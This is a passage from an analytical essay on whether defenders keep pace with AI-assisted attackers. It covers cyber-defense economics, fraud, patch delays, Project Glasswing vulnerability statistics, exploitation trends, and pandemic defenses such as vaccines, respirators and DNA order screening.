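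RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* likewise calls for tests with active defenders. Some early results favor the defense. In Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, attackers' success rate fell to between 0 and 55 percent, depending on the setup, when an automated defender closed connections and changed rules during the attack. Alias Robotics sells such tools, and the range is so wide that the results must depend heavily on the particular network.

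### Small budgets and other people's losses

A defender with every advantage on Lohn's list may still be unable to afford to use them. Cost is one of the concerns in Caleb Withers's report for CNAS (2025), since frontier capability is expensive to run. An attacker can spend heavily on one target, but defenders don't know which of them it will choose. If a hostile government spends $1 million on computing to get into one of 1,000 hospitals, the hospitals would together have to spend $1 billion to search their own systems as thoroughly.

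The hospitals don't have to duplicate all of that work. Where they run the same program, its maker can search it once for all of them. The cost argument therefore matters most for what differs between hospitals, such as settings, old machines and programs written by their own staff. High prices also keep poorer attackers out, though perhaps not for long. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy for well under half of what GPT-6 Astra needed, and $168 is within almost any criminal's budget.

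Easier attacks especially endanger organizations that run old software with few security staff. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that a shortage of skilled attackers has limited the number of attacks. An expert took about three weeks on average to turn a vulnerability into a working exploit, and most other stages of an attack also needed skilled people, but AI could remove this constraint.

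Suppose a criminal could make $5,000 by breaking into a small accounting firm, but the work would take $15,000 worth of an expert's time. The firm is safe even if its security is bad. If AI reduces the cost to $500, the firm becomes worth attacking, although nothing about it has changed. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research used similar reasoning in 2011 to explain why so many people with weak security come to no harm. Attackers skip targets who would bring in less money than the attack costs, so the people they skipped may have wrongly concluded that their security was adequate.

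These organizations are also the least able to adopt AI. BCS's *Securing the age of AI*, an interview with the intelligence agency GCHQ, describes the biggest emerging risk as a divide between organizations that can use AI for defense and those that can't. It also mentions utilities and hospitals that rely on industrial equipment designed without security in mind.

Some organizations could pay for better security but have little reason to, because much of the harm from a breach would fall on other people. For example, a clinic might be able to reduce its yearly risk of a serious breach from 15 percent to 5 percent by spending $100,000 a year. Suppose a breach would cost the clinic $500,000 and its patients $2 million. The protection would then be worth $250,000 a year to the clinic and its patients together, but only $50,000 (10 percent of $500,000) to the clinic, so a clinic that considers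 only its own finances won't buy it.

AI could help by making protection cheaper. At $40,000 a year, the clinic would buy it for its own benefit alone. If the price falls only to $60,000, the clinic still won't buy it, even though the protection would now be well worth the price to the clinic and its patients together. The NCSC's *Cyber chief*, published in November 2026, says that "tech on the cheap" has left British organizations with longstanding weaknesses that AI can now find and exploit.

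Rules about who pays for losses can change this. Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore gave a well-known example in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006). When American customers disputed a withdrawal from a cash machine, the bank had to prove them wrong or refund the money. British banks could more easily blame the customer, yet they spent more on security than American banks and still suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to staff becoming careless because they knew they could dismiss complaints.

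### Britain's Cyber Shield

The British government wants to provide some of this defense itself. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes a national system in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. "Red" agents would look for ways in and "blue" agents would defend against them. Computer Weekly reports that the agents might do this without human intervention.

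A shared system would answer part of the cost argument, because a small water company could use tools it could never afford to develop. The system could also learn from attacks across the whole country, giving it better signals than any single organization gets. The NCSC argues for speed on the grounds that AI already lets attackers find targets and flaws in minutes instead of weeks.

Chismon, who works for the agency building the system, raises the most serious doubts. The blue agents would have to act on live systems, including some that score badly on most of his five criteria, and he says agentic defense "will take time, effort, and research". The NCSC plans to publish a research agenda for the problems it still has to solve. But it expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, so it may not solve those problems in time.

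Cyber Shield also can't do much about neglected security. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, the NCSC says many organizations fail to follow established good practice. An agent may find a hospital's outdated server in seconds, but the hospital still has to pay for a new one and move its records without disrupting care.

Lohn points out that any such system is most capable when it has the most information and control, which also makes it a very attractive target. Anyone who took over an agent with permission to change settings at every British power company could do far more damage than by breaking into one company. The designers could limit this risk by giving each agent access to only a few systems, but they would lose some of the speed and overview that justify a national system.

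### Fraud, where the target is a person

Fraud is hard to defend against because criminals exploit people's trust, a weakness that software updates can't fix. The employee or customer who authorizes the payment has a legitimate account and the right password. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated fakes of colleagues.

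AI also makes ordinary fraud easier to personalize. In a 2024 experiment, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. Messages that an AI system researched and wrote by itself got 54 percent of recipients to click on a link, the same share as messages by human experts, while generic phishing emails got 12 percent. A criminal can now send well-written, personalized messages to many people instead of a few. But AI helped the defense too, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognizing well over 90 percent of the phishing messages in a set of emails and raising few false alarms.

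Americans' reported losses to internet crime keep rising and reached nearly $21 billion in 2025, 26 percent more than in 2024, according to the FBI's annual report. Most of the losses came from fraud. Defenders are not keeping pace by total loss, the most useful measure of this kind of harm.

It is much less clear that AI is the reason losses have grown. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for about $893 million, or 4 percent of the total. That figure is probably too low, because victims often can't tell whether a message or voice was AI-generated. But losses were already growing before generative AI was widely used. They rose 64 percent in 2021 and 49 percent in 2022. Since ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022, they have risen 21 to 33 percent a year. AI may have kept losses growing when they would otherwise have leveled off, but the totals alone can't show that.

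Both of Chismon's asymmetries apply to fraud. The criminal knows an attempt has worked when the money arrives, while the bank may learn of it only weeks later, or never if the victim is too ashamed to report it. The bank also harms an honest customer when it blocks the wrong payment. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. A screening system that catches 90 percent of the frauds and wrongly stops 0.5 percent of honest payments will block 90 frauds and about 5,000 honest payments a day. If better AI cuts the false alarm rate to 0.05 percent, the system will still block about 500 honest payments a day.

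Banks and companies control how payments are made, so they can limit what a deceived person can do alone. A company can require a second person to approve large transfers and to call the supplier or executive back on a number already on file. This works however good the imitation is, because it doesn't rely on anyone recognizing a fake. A bank can delay a large first payment to a new account for a day. These rules are inconvenient, and some victims trust the criminal so completely that they lie to their bank to get the payment through.

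Losses can fall when enough of these measures are used together. Australians reported losing A$3.1 billion to scams in 2022 and A$2.0 billion in 2024, while criminals' access to AI was improving. The government set up a National Anti-Scam Centre in 2023, through which banks, phone companies and the police share information about scams as they happen. Voice and video imitation has improved a great deal since 2024, so the decline doesn't show that the same measures would be enough today.

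Britain has tried to correct the incentives as well. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most customers who are tricked into sending money to criminals, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the receiving bank each pay half. The receiving bank is often best placed to notice that a new account belongs to a criminal, but before the rule it had little financial reason to check. Many of these scams begin on social media, but the rule doesn't require social media companies to pay anything.

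## Malware and the time it takes to repair software

Software makers, unlike banks, can send a repair to every user, but premise 3 requires the repair to arrive in time. Malware, or software written to do harm, has tested this for forty years. In some of the worst outbreaks, the repair had existed for weeks or months before the attack.

### Protection after the first victims

Fred Cohen, then a graduate student, published the first formal study of computer viruses in 1984. He defined a virus as a program that puts copies of itself, possibly altered, into other programs. In each of five trials on a Unix computer, his test virus gained complete control of the system in under an hour.

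Cohen also proved that no program can correctly judge, for every program, whether it is a virus. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on its own code, spreads if the answer is "harmless", and does nothing if the answer is "virus". Either answer would be wrong, so any real detector must miss some viruses, raise some false alarms, or sometimes fail to answer.

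The theorem doesn't limit how good an imperfect detector can be, and one that caught 99.9 percent of the viruses in circulation would be consistent with it. But attackers can always write a new virus that gets past a given detector, so antivirus companies have to keep working, with no equivalent of the longer keys that cryptographers can use.

For years antivirus companies relied mainly on signatures. When a customer sent in a new virus, analysts picked out a pattern of bytes that identified it and sent the pattern to every customer's scanner. Somebody had to be infected first. This method was tolerable when viruses spread on floppy disks over months, because a few infections led to protection for everybody else. It works less well when attackers alter their malware for each target. In 2014 Brian Dye, an executive at the antivirus maker Symantec, estimated that antivirus software caught only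 about 45 percent of attacks. Security companies have since added tools that look for suspicious behavior instead of known patterns.

A worm can also spread faster than anyone can write a signature. Slammer, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software, appeared on January 25, 2003. David Moore and colleagues reconstructed the outbreak and found that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes the worm had reached about 90 percent of the vulnerable machines on the internet, and it infected at least 75,000 in all. Thousands of Bank of America's cash machines stopped working.

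No analyst could have responded in ten minutes, but Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. Many administrators had put off installing it because the process was laborious. Others didn't know they had the software because it came inside another product, like the power company's old copy of curl. Microsoft had not patched all its own machines either.

The WannaCry malware struck on May 12, 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it. According to Britain's National Audit Office, it disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The infected hospitals were all running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Despite worldwide news coverage of the outbreak, some computers still lacked the patch six weeks later, when malware called NotPetya used the same flaw, among other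 methods, and did an estimated $10 billion of damage.

### What automatic updates changed

In the early 2000s, Windows users generally had to decide to install each patch. After a run of worms, Microsoft released a version of Windows XP in 2004 that pressed users to turn on automatic updates. Google's Chrome browser, released in 2008, updated itself without asking. Thomas Duebendorfer and Stefan Frei found in 2009 that 97 percent of active Chrome users had a new version within 21 days of its release. The figure was 85 percent for Firefox, 53 percent for Safari and 24 percent for Opera, whose users had to do more of the updating themselves.

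This is the best evidence for premise 3. When nobody has to decide whether to install a patch, it can reach nearly everyone in three weeks, and ordinary phones and laptops now get most of their patches this way. The machines that remain exposed are mainly servers, hospital equipment, routers and industrial controls, because their owners want to test each patch first or their makers have stopped issuing patches.

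Those owners have reason for caution besides accidents like CrowdStrike's faulty update, because anyone who takes over an update system can send malicious code to everyone who installs its updates. NotPetya's first victims received it as an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it.

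### The exposure window

The exposure window opens when attackers become able to use a vulnerability and closes when somebody installs the patch on a given machine. Two machines running the same program can therefore have very different windows. Defenders have to complete four steps to close one:

- Finding: someone on the defending side discovers a possible flaw.
- Verifying: someone confirms that the flaw is real, new and serious enough to matter.
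- Fixing: the maker writes, tests and releases a patch.
- Installing: the owner of each machine applies it.

All four steps add to the time attackers have to exploit a flaw they already know about, but if they learn about it from the patch, only the time taken to install the patch matters.

AI can shorten a machine's exposure to zero-days, which attackers know about before defenders do, while lengthening its exposure to flaws that attackers learn about from the patch. In an invented example, defenders need 300 days to find a flaw, 10 to verify it, 20 to fix it and 60 to install the patch. If attackers knew about the flaw from the start, the machine is exposed for 390 days. If they learn about it from the patch and need 20 days to prepare an attack, the machine is exposed for 40 days. If AI then cuts the defenders' search to 30 days and the attackers' preparation to 2, exposure falls to 120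 days in the first case but rises to 58 in the second.

Finding flaws faster also leads to more patches, each of which can reveal a flaw to attackers. Rescorla made this objection to publishing flaws, and it is stronger the longer owners take to install patches.

### Project Glasswing step by step

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program, offers the best public record of how flaws move through these steps. Anthropic itself also searches open-source programs for flaws and reports them to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

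Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22, 2026, Mythos Preview had found 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious, meaning high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as serious. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, about one in seven.

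Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were still within the 90 days that finders customarily allow before they publish a flaw. Some maintainers had probably released patches without announcing them, so Anthropic's count would miss them. And maintainers were so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

Later figures help to test these reasons. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard covering flaws of every severity, and the table compares its November figures with those Anthropic gave in May.

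| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, the 90-day period had long since ended for all of Anthropic's May reports. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 reports, maintainers would have patched only 39 percent of them. The 90-day period therefore explains much less about why so few were patched than it seemed to in May. Maintainers may have patched some of the rest without announcing it, and some may be false alarms, because Anthropic sent 1,129 of the May reports without an outside review.

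Maintainers do appear to be overloaded. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, is the project's most persistent critic. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) points out that Anthropic's own records don't match. In early September, the dashboard listed 421 of 26,153 findings as patched, while Anthropic's ledger of individual findings listed 202 as fixed.

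Between September and November the ledger gained only 15 fixes, while the dashboard gained 208. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) presents the ledger's small increase as a sign that repair has stalled. The ledger's count is probably too low, since Garrity himself had found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic by November, twice the ledger's 217 fixes. Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally and in bulk, which may explain part of the difference.

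VulnCheck also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings. This comparison makes repair look worse than it is, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. The dashboard's figure is still low, at 12 percent of the flaws that Anthropic had reported.

Other criticisms are better supported. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical and maintainers only 51.3 percent. Anthropic says that 94.2 percent of the findings that reviewers checked were real, but its definition of "real" includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. By early November, curl's maintainers had assessed 25 of Anthropic's 34 reports. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity.

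The ledger also listed about 1,670 duplicates in November, compared with two in September. Garrity had warned that other people would find the same flaws while Anthropic's findings waited for review. If other defenders can find them, attackers with similar models probably can too, so a flaw becomes more dangerous the longer it goes unreported.

Most of the delay comes from verification. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that as of October 8, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and manually reviewed about 6,000. Anthropic then launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and check the results themselves. Maintainers get findings sooner this way, but they also take on the verification that Anthropic could not keep up with.

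Maintainers and software companies described the same problem at a July forum of the CVE Program (2026), which assigns public identifiers to vulnerabilities. Some participants said they were receiving ten times as many reports as before. They said false reports now often look as professional as real ones, so people have to spend time checking them, and many mentioned burnout.

Repair goes much faster when the people who find a flaw also own the code and have staff to fix it, as with Firefox. Anthropic says companies using its Claude Security tool on their own programs patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. At the July forum, a speaker from the bank Capital One said about 80 percent of the AI-written fixes he discussed needed no changes, although people still reviewed them. He added that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is dangerous than it would take to fix it.

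Volunteers lack that kind of staff. In August, Anthropic set up a fund with $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to TNW (2026). The fund will support patching, automated patching, and designs that prevent whole classes of attack. The credits cover AI use, but the July forum suggests that the scarcest resource is experienced people to check the results.

### Installing the patch

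Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer has released a fix, but notes that users may not have widely installed it. Studies of installation in large organizations mostly find delays of weeks or months.

The credit rating agency Moody's found that half of the vulnerabilities attackers were known to be using remained unpatched after 87 days (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). For flaws with no known exploitation, the median was 107 days. Owners evidently gave priority to the dangerous flaws, but patched them only about three weeks sooner. The data date from February 2026 and cover flaws from the previous two years, so they describe the situation before AI began discovering flaws in large numbers.

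ThreatCluster's *AI Accelerates Vulnerability Exploitation* summarizes the 2026 edition of Verizon's annual report on data breaches. The share of organizations that fully patched known exploited flaws fell from 38 percent to 26 percent, and the median time to fix such flaws rose to 43 days. Because only about a quarter of organizations fixed all of these flaws, the median probably covers only completed repairs, which may be one reason it is half of Moody's figure.

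The security company Detectify examined 1,293 firms and found that 86 to 97 percent of their open critical and high-severity flaws were at least 90 days old (Zorz, 2026, *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*). A count of open flaws overrepresents the slowest repairs. If a firm learned of 100 flaws a month, fixed 90 of them within a week and left the other 10 for two years, about 80 percent of its open flaws at any moment would be over 90 days old. The figure therefore shows that firms have a backlog of old flaws, but not that they repair most flaws slowly.

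The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, now recommends patching within as little as three days when attackers are already using a flaw or could easily do so. The medians above are 14 and 29 times as long. For the machines these medians cover, premise 3 fails at the last step, as it did with Slammer and WannaCry.

### Whether attacks rose

Attacks might be expected to increase if defenders are repairing software slowly while discoveries multiply. Disclosures have increased, with the public catalog gaining more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November 18, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). Microsoft published about 100 advisories a month before June and 1,415 in October.

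AI is not the only cause of the rise in published vulnerabilities. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* traces an earlier acceleration to October 2022 and finds that only 24 of the 100 most prolific publishers had recently sped up. People have to decide which flaws deserve an entry and find time to write it, so the count reflects their capacity as well as the number of flaws found.

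Google (Greig, 2026, in *Google*), Cisco's security research group Talos (Rosendahl, 2026, in *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*) and VulnCheck (Garrity, 2026, in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*) also count the flaws that attackers have used. All three report that exploitation has grown more slowly than disclosure.

| Count | Period | Disclosed flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | January to August 2026 | Monthly number up 113%, from 5,045 to 10,740 | 141, against 127 in all of 2025 |
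| Talos | To the end of September 2026, against a year earlier | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026, against the previous half-year | Up 45% | Up 10%, to 495 |

Google found the largest rise in exploitation, from 11 exploited flaws a month in 2025 to about 18 a month in 2026, an increase of two thirds. Talos found that CISA's public list of exploited flaws grew 37 percent, only slightly faster than the 30 percent of the year before. The list may have grown faster since then. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions by November 27, 45 percent more than its figure of 224 for 2025.

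These counts differ so much partly because each organization has its own standard of evidence. Of the 495 flaws VulnCheck counted, it saw attackers use 61 against its decoy machines in the first half of 2026. CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. Google appears to count only flaws that became known and were used within the same period.

Rapid7, another security company, tracked 43 newly exploited high-severity and critical flaws in the third quarter. Its head of intelligence, Christiaan Beek, says that discoveries of flaws have surged but a matching rise in exploitation "hasn't materialized". AI played an operational role in 8 percent of the threat reports that Rapid7 followed, and people still chose the targets in documented cases, according to *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026).

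Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) draws a more worrying conclusion from similar evidence, finding that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. The researchers attribute the rise in exploitation mainly to attackers' rapid use of flaws that makers have already patched, rather than to a surge in zero-days. They think attackers may be using AI to work backward from patches and announcements.

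One of Greig's examples shows how a defender's discovery can help attackers. A research company's AI agent found a flaw in remote-access software made by BeyondTrust. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within seven. Owners who took 87 days to install the patch, the median in the Moody's study, would have been exposed that whole time.

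### Why the delay figures differ

Published figures for the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation in 2026 range from eight hours to nine months. They can't all measure how fast attackers are, and they differ mostly because organizations include different flaws.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 3 days on average | 43 serious flaws newly exploited in the third quarter of 2026, from Rapid7 |
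| 80 days, median | All 495 flaws that VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026, whatever their age |
| 272 days, median | 1,656 flaws on CISA's list since it began |

The same attacks can produce very different but correct figures for the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use by attackers. Suppose attackers start using seven flaws this quarter, 0, 2, 7, 80, 150, 400 and 1,400 days after their disclosure. An analyst who counts only the three newest flaws will report an average of 3 days. Another who counts all seven will report a median of 80 days, or an average of 291.

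The 272-day figure comes from Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, and appears to count the days until CISA listed each flaw. CISA started the list only in November 2021, so a flaw that attackers first used in 2017 could count as a four-year delay. Heaton also finds that almost 13 percent of flaws were listed on or before the day they were published, and 47 percent more than a year after. ThreatCluster repeats the eight-hour figure, down from 53 days in 2024, without saying which flaws it covers.

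Defenders can use Rapid7's short figures to judge how quickly to patch a serious new flaw that attackers are likely to want. Heaton's longer figures show that an old flaw isn't safe just because nobody attacked it in its first year.

Trends within a single series are more informative than comparisons between series, but the trends are also mixed. VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, which suggests that attackers became faster. But the share of flaws that attackers used by the day of publication fell from 29 to 23 percent. About 200 flaws reached VulnCheck's list within 31 days of publication, almost the same as in earlier periods, although there were far more new flaws. Talos considered only flaws from 2026 on CISA's list and found that 29 percent had entered the list on the day of publication, two percentage points more than in 2025.

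### More flaws than attackers need

Attackers exploit only a small share of disclosed flaws, so the number of new flaws is a poor measure of danger. In VulnCheck's data, the number of newly exploited flaws fell from 2.7 percent of the number published in late 2023 to 1.4 percent in early 2026. When Dontje (2026) examined Microsoft's 975 September flaws in *There's only so much code*, attackers had used three of them. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) also finds that real attacks concentrate on a small group of flaws.

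Attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets, and they use the same ones against many victims. They already had more than they needed, so doubling the supply helped them little. This also makes the Glasswing backlog less alarming, provided defenders can tell which few flaws attackers will want and repair those first.

A list of exploited flaws does not show that defenders are keeping pace, because it doesn't measure harm. Each flaw counts once, whether attackers use it against one company or a hundred thousand. In 2017 the flaw behind the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks would have added only one entry to the list. The number of exploited flaws could therefore rise by 10 percent while losses doubled, or by two thirds while losses fell.

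The comparison may also be too early. Attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its disclosure, so the 2026 flaws have had little time to appear on these lists. Garrity accepts that the number of exploited flaws may still rise, as the number of disclosed flaws has. The lists also leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

Attackers have so far used flaws discovered with AI about as often as flaws in general. Of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck could attribute to AI-assisted discovery by the middle of the year, attackers had used 14, or 1.3 percent. By November they had used two of the 442 credited to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as evidence that the danger was overhyped. But the sample contains only flaws that defenders found and announced, usually after preparing a patch. An attacker who finds a zero-day with AI has no reason to record how.

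The reassuring explanation also depends on what has limited attackers. If they lacked skilled labor rather than flaws, more flaws would make little difference, which fits the 2026 data. But AI also reduces the need for skilled labor, as the example of the small accounting firm showed. Criminals would then be able to use the thousands of disclosed flaws on unpatched machines that they previously had no time for.

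### Whether the flood will subside

Talos expects the number of new vulnerabilities to level off and then fall. Its researchers argue that AI is working through decades of old code and finding familiar types of flaw. They compare this to format string flaws, a programming mistake that researchers first recognized as a security problem in 2000. Hinton (2026) recounts in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that discoveries of these flaws climbed until 2005 and then declined. Talos thinks AI will similarly run out of flaws to find in old code and will check new code before release.

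This restates the discovery model's long-run prediction and supports the weak form of the claim, that defenders eventually catch up. But the analogy is imperfect. Format string flaws were one simple kind of mistake, which compilers (the programs that turn source code into working software) began to warn about. AI models find many kinds, and in Firefox and curl each new model has found flaws that earlier ones missed. Developers are also writing new code faster with AI, and not all of them will check it first.

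A peak in disclosures would also be hard to interpret. Anthropic alone had more than 31,000 possible flaws awaiting review in November. If reviewers and maintainers are already working at full capacity, the public count could level off while many flaws remain to be found. Comparing independent searches of the same code would be a better guide to how many remain.

Format string flaws took five years to peak. If AI's discoveries of software flaws followed the same course from April 2026, they would peak in 2031, and organizations would have to install an unusually large number of patches every month until then. Even after the peak, the old flaws would remain on every unpatched machine. A third of the exploited flaws in Rosendahl's count for 2026 dated from 2025 or earlier.

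## Synthetic biology, where few defenses can be sent out as updates

Premise 3, that defense reaches the people exposed in time, is harder to satisfy in biology than in software. Chrome can deliver a patch to nearly all its active users within three weeks. But when a new disease appears, scientists have to develop a vaccine or drug and test it on volunteers. Factories then have to make billions of doses, health workers have to deliver them, and each person has to agree to take one.

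Synthetic biology is the design and construction of genetic material. Researchers use it to make vaccines, medicines and industrial enzymes, but many governments fear that AI could help someone use it to make a dangerous pathogen. No known epidemic has started this way, so nobody can count attacks the way Google and Talos count exploited flaws. The best available test of the defenses is how they performed against a natural pandemic, with harm measured in deaths.

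### How long the COVID-19 vaccines took

The COVID-19 vaccines arrived faster than any new vaccine before them. The previous record, from the 1960s, was about four years.

| Date | Event | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| January 11, 2020 | Chinese researchers publish the virus's genome | 0 |
| January 13, 2020 | Moderna and US government scientists settle on a vaccine design | 2 |
| March 16, 2020 | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 65 |
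| July 27, 2020 | Moderna and Pfizer begin their large trials | 198 |
| November 9, 2020 | Pfizer and its partner BioNTech announce that their vaccine works | 303 |
| December 2, 2020 | Britain authorizes the Pfizer vaccine | 326 |
| Early November 2021 | Half the world's people have had at least one dose | About 660 |

Designing a vaccine took two days, and most of the remaining time went into testing and preparing for production. An instant design from AI would have shortened the wait for authorization by less than 1 percent. AI might save much more time against a less familiar virus. Scientists could work quickly in 2020 because years of research on related coronaviruses had shown them what to target, whereas four decades of work have not produced a vaccine against HIV.

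Testing is hard to speed up because researchers have to wait for participants to fall ill. Pfizer's trial enrolled about 43,000 people, and its main result came from 170 cases of COVID-19, 162 of them in the placebo group. Those cases accumulated within months only because the virus was spreading widely. Governments also spent heavily to save time. The United States committed more than $10 billion before anyone knew which vaccines would work, so that factories could start production during the trials.

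Most of the deaths came after the first vaccine was authorized. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that about 14.8 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have in normal years, about 10 million of them in 2021. By the time half the world's population had received a dose, only about 4 percent of people in low-income countries had.

Many Americans chose not to get vaccinated even though they could easily get a dose by the middle of 2021. Researchers at Brown University and Microsoft estimated that nearly 319,000 of the Americans who died between January 2021 and April 2022 would have lived if every adult had taken the vaccine.

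Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that the vaccines still prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year of use. This fits the weak form of the claim, in which defenders eventually catch up, but the strong form failed because millions of people died.

The closest thing to a software update was the 2022 Covid booster, which updated an existing vaccine. The Omicron variant, which partly escaped the original vaccines, became known in November 2021. At the end of June 2022, American regulators asked for boosters aimed at its latest forms, and they authorized them two months later without waiting for a trial of how well they prevented disease. Even so, the boosters did not reach the public until nine months after the variant appeared, and fewer than a fifth of Americans took them.

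### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, a plan to have a vaccine ready for authorization and large-scale production within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. CEPI, an international fund for vaccine development supported by governments and foundations, leads much of the work. It aims to develop prototype vaccines in advance for the main families of viruses that infect people, and to keep trial sites and factories ready.

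The 100 days end at authorization. If delivery then took as long as it did for COVID-19, half the world would have a first dose after about 434 days instead of 660. Imperial College researchers estimated that meeting the target in 2020 would have prevented another 8.3 million deaths by the end of 2021, or about 11 million if countries had also sped up delivery by investing in manufacturing and health systems.

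The plan depends on governments paying for preparation between pandemics, and their commitment varies. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type Pfizer and Moderna had made. Also, a prototype helps only if the new virus resembles it.

### Defenses that work against an unknown disease

Some defenses work before anyone knows what the disease is. Bengio and colleagues write that better disease surveillance, less indoor transmission, and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses can at least partly reduce biological risks. Respirators and other protective equipment also work before the disease is identified.

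Most disease surveillance looks for particular known diseases. Laboratories can also sequence all the genetic material in a sample of sewage, or in swabs from air travelers, and look for anything unfamiliar that is becoming more common. If infections double every five days, detecting an outbreak 20 days earlier makes it possible to respond when there are a sixteenth as many cases, though the warning protects people only if somebody acts on it. Governments pay for most of this work. The US wastewater program, which began in 2020, mainly tracks known diseases. In its 2026 budget request, the White House proposed cutting the program's funding from about $125 million a year to $25 million.

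Respirators work on the first day of an outbreak if people already have them, because they filter particles out of the air whatever the particles contain. The common N95 type stops at least 95 percent of the particles in a standard test. But in early 2020 the US government's stockpile held about 12 million N95s, less than 1 percent of the 3.5 billion that officials thought a severe pandemic would require.

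Reusable respirators could make preparation cheaper. Buying one for each of 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion, assuming a price of $30 each. Governments stockpile protective equipment mainly for health workers, so employers or individuals would have to buy most of the respirators for other workers.

Cleaner indoor air protects people without requiring them to do anything. Building managers can bring in more outdoor air, filter the air already inside, or kill airborne germs with ultraviolet light. In the standard model of airborne infection, the Wells–Riley equation, a person's chance of infection in a shared room is

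P = 1 − e^(−k/Q)

Here Q is the flow of clean air, and k combines how infectious the other people are, how much air the person breathes and how long the person stays. If the chance of infection is 20 percent, doubling the flow reduces it to about 11 percent, and a second doubling reduces it to about 5 percent.

Reductions of this size can decide whether an outbreak grows. An outbreak grows if each infected person infects 1.6 others, but if cleaner air and respirators together prevent half of those infections, the number falls to 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks. Evidence from real buildings is encouraging but limited. In a study of more than 10,000 Italian classrooms, mechanical ventilation was associated with at least a 74 percent lower risk of COVID-19 transmission. However, only 316 of the classrooms had it, and the study did not assign it at random, so other differences between schools may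 explain part of the result.

Building owners usually pay for cleaner air, while most of the benefit goes to the people inside and those they would otherwise infect. Owners therefore have little incentive to buy it, like the clinic that would bear only a fifth of the losses from a data breach. In 2023 ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard for controlling infection through indoor air, but it binds owners only where building codes adopt it.

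### Checking orders for DNA

Screening DNA orders can stop some attacks before anyone falls ill. Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms. If an order matches, the company checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it. Many customers do, because vaccine researchers need the same material.

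Suppliers pay for these checks, so a company that skips them can undercut the others. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* calls cost a major barrier to wider screening and cites an estimate of £0.95 per order for checking a customer's legitimacy. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* presents a free automated system for checking the sequences, which might persuade countries to regulate without fear of disadvantaging their own companies.

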